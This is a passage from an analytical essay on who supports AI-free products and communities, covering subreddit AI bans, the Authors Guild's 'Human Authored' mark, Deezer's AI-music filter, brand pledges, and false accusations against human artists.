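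### Are buyers thinking of the workers?

Many people say they care about the livelihoods of human writers. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Of these, 63.9% (about 23% of all participants) gave concern for writers' livelihoods as a reason, 81.1% said human writing was more meaningful, and 32.5% had ethical or environmental concerns about AI. People could choose several reasons from a list, so some may have ticked concern for writers without having thought of it before. And those who said they would pay more for human writing didn't offer noticeably more for the story when they believed a human had written it.

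Conlon and Schwardmann tested concern for workers more directly, in a study of 549 buyers. Some learned that a game's designer would receive whatever they offered for the game, while others learned that their offer wouldn't affect the designer's pay. Buyers offered no more when the money went to the designer.

This shows that people didn't value a chance to give a stranger a few cents, but they may still care about someone losing a job to AI. Buyers considered each game separately, so paying for an AI game took nothing away from a human designer. A study could detect concern about displacement more easily by telling some buyers that a studio had replaced its illustrators with AI, and others that it had used the same AI and kept all its illustrators.

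The games market also offers a weak test of whether competing with AI makes people react more strongly to the label. The 296 buyers in the first study had all just designed games for money, and two-thirds had watched an AI design one by itself. Watching the AI reduced their pride in the games they made afterwards by 0.14 standard deviations and made them less willing to pay to display their work on a public website. But the label had no significant effect on what these buyers offered. An hour of designing games is very different from a career, and the buyers were competing with one another as well as with AI.

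General attitudes to AI seem to affect people's choices only moderately when the work isn't labelled. In the picture test, 47% of the people most negative about AI art chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of the most positive. AI had made 26 of the 50 pictures, so choosing at random would have given 52%.

Abel and Johnson found that the effect of the AI label didn't differ significantly by age, gender, education, reading habits or familiarity with AI. They didn't compare people whose work AI had taken with everyone else, which would be hard to do in an experiment on the general public because there are so few such people.

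## Who creates and supports AI-free products and communities?

Writers' organisations, clothing brands, a music service and thousands of online communities now offer ways to avoid AI. If harm explains who takes part, people whose income AI threatens should be the ones starting these efforts, and people who have already lost something to AI should be the most drawn to them. The certificates that writers can put on their books do come from people whose income AI threatens. It is hard to test directly whether these efforts appeal most to people AI has harmed, but far more people say they want to avoid AI than can have lost work to it.

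### How people keep AI out

AI-free products and communities exclude generative AI. AI-minimal ones limit it, label it or let people switch it off.

The simplest form of AI-free community is one that bans AI content. Reddit consists of discussion communities called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators write their own rules. The rule at r/Art, which had nearly 22 million members in early 2023, was "No 'AI' art, ever", according to Hyperallergic's *Artist Banned From Subreddit Over Work Resembling AI Art*. Moderators usually enforce such rules by judgement, based on members' reports, odd changes of style, and the account's history. They sometimes also run text through detection software.

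The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. Authors sign a legal promise that humans wrote the text, apart from trivial changes such as grammar corrections. They then receive a seal and a registration number that anyone can look up, according to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*. The Guild verifies the author's identity but doesn't examine the book. By March 2026, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

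Some companies make a public pledge instead. In October 2025 the American clothing brand Aerie promised never to use AI to generate or alter images of people. PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* describes this and similar pledges but mentions no outside checks on them.

In October 2026, the music-streaming service Deezer announced an AI-minimal option, a switch due by the end of the year that will remove fully AI-generated tracks and albums, and the artists behind them, from a user's search results. Deezer already keeps such tracks out of its recommendations. It identifies them with its own software, which recognises the output of popular music generators such as Suno and Udio (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Detection doesn't rely on uploaders to disclose their use of AI, but the switch won't affect songs that are only partly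 AI-generated.

### The reasons in the rules

The number of Reddit communities with rules about AI more than doubled in 16 months. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Cornell Tech, collected data on more than 300,000 subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. Among the 227,737 English-language communities that appeared both times, the number with AI rules rose from 1,348 to 2,808. That was 1.2% of the total, but the share was 17% among the largest 1% of communities.

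AI rules were most common in communities about art and celebrities. Among communities with any published rules, the study's figures imply that about 20% of art communities and 17% of celebrity communities had a rule about AI. The figure was 4% across all topics and about 1% for support groups.

The researchers then used a language model to sort 4,458 AI rules by the reasons moderators gave in them, after checking the model's labels against their own. A rule could have more than one reason.

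| Reason given | Share of AI rules |
|---|---|
| Low quality | 13.2% |
| Inauthentic | 11.9% |
| Low effort | 11.1% |
| Not original content | 7.0% |
| Spam | 3.3% |
| Off topic | 3.1% |
| Ethics | 3.0% |
| Misleading | 1.7% |
| Against policy | 1.4% |
| Not human | 0.9% |
| Inaccurate | 0.8% |

The researchers had no category for harm to creators. The closest was ethics, which moderators mentioned less than a quarter as often as low quality. Under a separate set of labels, 16.5% of AI rules fell under copyright and piracy, rising to 25.5% in art communities, but those rules mainly require members to credit artists and post original work. Even if every rule labelled as ethics or copyright were about AI harming artists, such rules would make up less than a fifth of the total.

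Authenticity also means something different here from what it meant in the experiments on AI-labelled stories and art. Almost half of the AI rules in celebrity communities gave inauthenticity as a reason, and 77% covered "fakes", mostly heavily edited photographs. A ban on such photographs is weak evidence of whether fans think AI should make art. Assuming celebrity communities have about as many AI rules each as other communities, they account for more than two-thirds of all the rules that mention inauthenticity. In other communities, only about 4% of AI rules mention it, slightly more than mention ethics.

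Lloyd and colleagues suggest that practical concerns about content and reputation may drive these rules more than ideological objections do. But the percentages in the table total 57%, so moderators gave none of these reasons in at least 43% of the rules. One rule simply bans AI and links to a fundraiser for protecting artists from it. Moderators tend to write rules after a dispute, so a community whose members all detest AI may never need a rule against it.

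### What moderators say when someone asks

Moderators mentioned harm to artists more often in interviews than in their rules. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 moderators that summer. Eleven thought people who posted AI content were missing the point of the community. The point of r/WritingPrompts, for example, is to give writers practice. Five described AI content as a form of stealing or plagiarism. A moderator of r/wow, a World of Warcraft community, called it "a matter of stealing w/o consent". Another felt a duty to support artists and authors whose work had been exploited to train AI models.

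Five out of 15 is a much larger share than the 3% of rules that mention ethics. The interviews can't show how common the view is, because the researchers mostly approached large communities that already had AI rules. Still, the interviews suggest that the published rules understate concern for artists.

Such concern is sociotropic unless the moderators are artists themselves, and the study doesn't report whether any of them had lost income. But AI had taken up some moderators' time, which is a realised harm, though very different from losing commissions. When a network of automated accounts used AI to write posts on r/AskHistorians, the volunteer moderators couldn't remove the posts fast enough.

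Many members share the moderators' dislike of AI posts. In a survey reported in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), more than half of respondents preferred to avoid AI-generated material in posts and worried that its spread makes people less motivated to take part. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) found that some creative communities remove AI art immediately and may permanently ban people for posting it, while r/aianimeart accepts only AI art and r/aiArt forbids members to question whether someone used AI. Neither study repeats the count of AI rules, so they don't show whether the growth continued after November 2024.

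### How Twin Peaks fans won a ban

Sometimes members force reluctant moderators to ban AI-generated content. In 2025 a moderator of r/twinpeaks, a community for fans of the television series, announced that such content was welcome and that members would label it voluntarily so others could filter it out. The moderator acknowledged that AI can hurt real artists but argued that nothing could stop it.

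Members of the Twin Peaks subreddit protested by flooding it with AI images of the show's hero, Dale Cooper, and scripts written by ChatGPT. After about two days, the moderators banned AI content and deleted the protest posts, according to 404 Media's *Pissed-off Fans Flooded the Twin Peaks Reddit With AI Slop*. The subreddit had apparently not banned AI content before. The moderators had argued about a ban for months, and one of them had twice proposed it and been outvoted. She resigned over the dispute.

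The protesters rejected the moderators' offer of a filter. A filter might have satisfied many of them if they had only wanted to keep bad pictures off their own screens, although it depended on people labelling their posts honestly. The moderator who resigned said the announcement had missed the point that AI art steals from artists and damages the environment. Both are objections to harm done to other people. A small group can fill a subreddit with posts, and nobody recorded how many people took part or how many of them were artists.

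The only reason given in the new policy, as 404 Media quotes it, is that AI search results often contain misinformation. The policy doesn't mention artists, so researchers who read only the policy would have concluded that the community was worried about accuracy.

Members can also disagree. In the 2023 interviews, a moderator of r/museum recalled that users' protests against AI images had led to a complete ban. When the moderators slowly relaxed the ban, other members protested.

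### Who has money at stake?

People who run human-made certificates often earn their living from the work they certify, or from those who make it. Mary Rasenberger, the Authors Guild's chief executive, said the organisation created its mark because members asked for it, after efforts to get AI-generated books labelled had failed. The Writers' Union of Canada launched a similar programme in November 2026, which one of its organisers describes in The Book (and Bird) Room's newsletter *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026). An author founded Verify My Writing, a paid service. HINOKODO's *Human Made* offers a free set of icons with a suggested message that buyers are supporting people with "dreams, passions, & bills".

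This fits the self-interest explanation, but fear of future losses may matter more than losses already suffered, since a seal might help sell the next book but can't bring back a cancelled contract. In *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, the publishing journalist Jane Friedman suspects that certification appeals to writers who feel insecure in the current market or want to broadcast an anti-AI stance. She also reports two other motives suggested by the founder of Verify My Writing, pride in having done the work and standing out from competitors. None of this shows whether writers who certify their books have lost more income than those who don't.

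Personal loss can explain very little of customers' support for AI-free products. Deezer (2025) commissioned an Ipsos survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries. Of the 6,791 who used streaming services, 45% wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music. In Dixon's poll of employed Americans, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI. If the same share of streaming users had lost a job to AI, and all of them wanted the filter, they would be only one in 15 of the people who wanted it.

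Similarly, half of the 1,539 American consumers surveyed by the research firm Gartner said they would rather buy from brands that avoid generative AI in their marketing, PYMNTS reports. A better test would be whether people who have lost work to AI are more likely than similar people who haven't to join an AI-free community, buy a certified book or pay extra for one. Surveys that make this comparison are hard to find, and the published results from Deezer and Gartner don't break down answers by personal loss.

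These surveys also don't show what people will do. Turning on Deezer's switch is free, and most users would barely notice a difference. Fully AI-generated tracks account for 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If the rate is still that high, real listening to these tracks makes up less than 0.5% of all streams. Someone who turns on the switch may therefore be expressing a principle, or preparing for a time when AI music is harder to avoid. Once the switch is available, Deezer could find out how many of the 45% use it.

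Demand for certified books is even less clear. Friedman says no studies show that a certificate increases a book's market value, and that publishers don't seem eager to certify their books. Yet her copyeditor, a keen reader of fiction, said she would value a reliable sign that a human had written a book.

Aerie has the most encouraging sales figures. PYMNTS reports that sales rose 23% in the last quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, just after the pledge, while Huxiu's *从欧莱雅到联合利华* (2026) reports an 18% rise in comparable sales. But new products, prices or advertising could have caused the increase. Aerie had also promised in 2014 not to retouch its models, so customers who like unaltered bodies already had a reason to shop there.

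### Human artists accused of using AI

Bans on AI can hurt the artists they are meant to protect. Around the start of 2023, r/Art banned Ben Moran, an artist in Vietnam, over a picture he said he had made in Photoshop. Moran offered to send the working file. According to Hyperallergic, a moderator replied, "I don't believe you", and told him to find a different style because nobody would believe him. Other artists reposted the picture in solidarity, and the moderators temporarily closed the community to the public, complaining of coordinated attacks.

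Even careful moderators will mistakenly remove many human-made pictures if most of the work they see is human-made. Suppose people submit 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are AI-generated, and moderators judge both kinds correctly 90% of the time. They will remove 90 AI-generated pictures and 90 human-made ones, so half of the pictures they remove will be human-made. If only 50 of the 1,000 pictures were AI-generated, that share would rise to about two-thirds.

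Eight of the 15 moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed worried about distrust within their communities, including false accusations. One moderator who tested a detection tool found that it flagged every poem as AI. A moderator of r/changemyview, a debating community, said they combined several kinds of evidence and always tried to talk to the person before deciding. This approach would have helped Moran, who had evidence to offer, but it helps less when the accused person has kept no drafts.

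The problem extends beyond Reddit. Friedman worries that authors will accuse rivals they dislike of using AI. The Canadian organiser complains of a "gotcha" trend in which people secretly run other writers' work through AI detectors and publicise the results. The cookware company Le Creuset paid an artist to shoot and edit a video by hand over several days, but viewers asked whether it was AI, and some didn't believe the company's denial.

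A false accusation could make an artist resent AI, the ban or both. Moran publicised his case with the hashtag #NoAI and told Hyperallergic that AI's development was bad for artists.

### Labels that rest on the maker's word

Critics of the Authors Guild's certificate object that it relies on authors' promises. *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, from Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about scams, calls honour-system certificates "deceptive by their very nature" because most of the public will assume that someone has checked the book. Friedman worries less about scammers than about ordinary authors who aren't entirely honest. After talking to small presses, she guessed that between a quarter and a half of works, particularly non-fiction, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text.

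The Guild replies that publishing already works this way. Authors promise their publishers that a book is original, and publishers rely on the contract rather than testing the claim. Someone who lies to get the mark could be liable for breach of contract, trademark infringement and probably consumer fraud. The Guild also limits how many books an author can register in a year and asks readers to report misuse. It says it will consider detection software if it finds a fair and reliable system.

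This is a good answer to the charge that the promise is worthless, but a weaker one to the charge that it misleads readers. Liability deters people only if they think they might get caught, and the Guild itself says it knows of no truly reliable way to detect AI text. People can detect a plagiarised novel by comparing it with the original, but an AI-written chapter usually has no original.

Stricter schemes have their own difficulties:

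- Verify My Writing scans the text with detection software called Pangram and awards a seal to books that score at least 95 out of 100 for human writing. A human author whose style confuses the software could be refused one.
- Authortegrity planned to combine detection with identity checks and early drafts, but it counted a book as human-authored if a person had created just half of it. Writer Beware reports that the service was on hold in January 2026. Its founder's book-design company had said it would use generative AI in covers unless authors opted out.
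- The Certificate of Embodied Production, for music, rules out software that corrects pitch or timing as well as generative AI. This excludes a lot of music that people would normally call human-made.

Jeffrey Anthony, who runs the music certificate and so has an interest in the argument, writes in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) that a promise on an upload form would be hard to enforce. A distributor that rejected a song would need evidence, an appeals process and perhaps lawyers, and the musician could take the song to another distributor.

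### People who rely on AI tools

AI-free rules can also exclude people who can't take part without AI. Three of the moderators in the 2023 interviews had seen non-native English speakers use it to improve their writing. They considered this a legitimate motive but said they would rather hear the person's own voice, even in imperfect English. That may reassure someone who is shy about making mistakes, but not someone who can't write the post without help. Lloyd and colleagues also cite research showing that detection software is biased towards classifying non-native speakers' writing as AI-generated, so these writers may be suspected even when they follow the rule.

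The same problem could affect a disabled writer who uses AI to turn rough dictation into finished prose. The Authors Guild allows grammar checkers, but a full AI edit may disqualify a book. Its rule of thumb is whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim co-authorship.

Other writers think the Guild is too permissive. Some objected to terms that let authors use AI for brainstorming and outlining, and the Guild responded with *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*. Its FAQ still allows this, as long as no AI-generated text ends up in the book. Any definition that satisfies these writers will tend to alienate those who find the Guild too strict.

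Communities can avoid some of this conflict by asking people to disclose their use of AI instead of banning it. About 18% of the AI rules on Reddit required disclosure, 24% banned AI with exceptions, and 55% banned it entirely.

### Human faces, AI behind the scenes

Brands that promise human images often use AI for other tasks. Aerie uses it for post-production tasks such as lighting. Coterie, which sells baby products, keeps AI images out of its social media marketing but uses AI in customer service and operations. The cosmetics company L'Oréal bans realistic AI-generated faces and bodies from its public communications but uses AI to analyse skin, personalise formulas and manage its supply chain, according to Huxiu.

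Critics can fairly say that such companies profit from an AI-free image while still using AI. The companies' best defence is that their pledges never covered the whole business. Aerie's pledge covers pictures of people, and Dove, a Unilever brand, promised in 2024 never to use AI to create or distort images of women in advertising. An AI-generated face in a skincare advert could also mislead customers about what the product does, a risk that using AI to plan deliveries doesn't carry.

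Whether the defence succeeds depends on why a customer objects to AI. A customer who wants to see real bodies gets what Aerie promised. One who worries about models' and photographers' jobs gets part of what she wants, since the company still needs people to photograph. One who objects to AI's electricity use or its effects on office workers gets very little from the pledge, and may not realise this from the advert.
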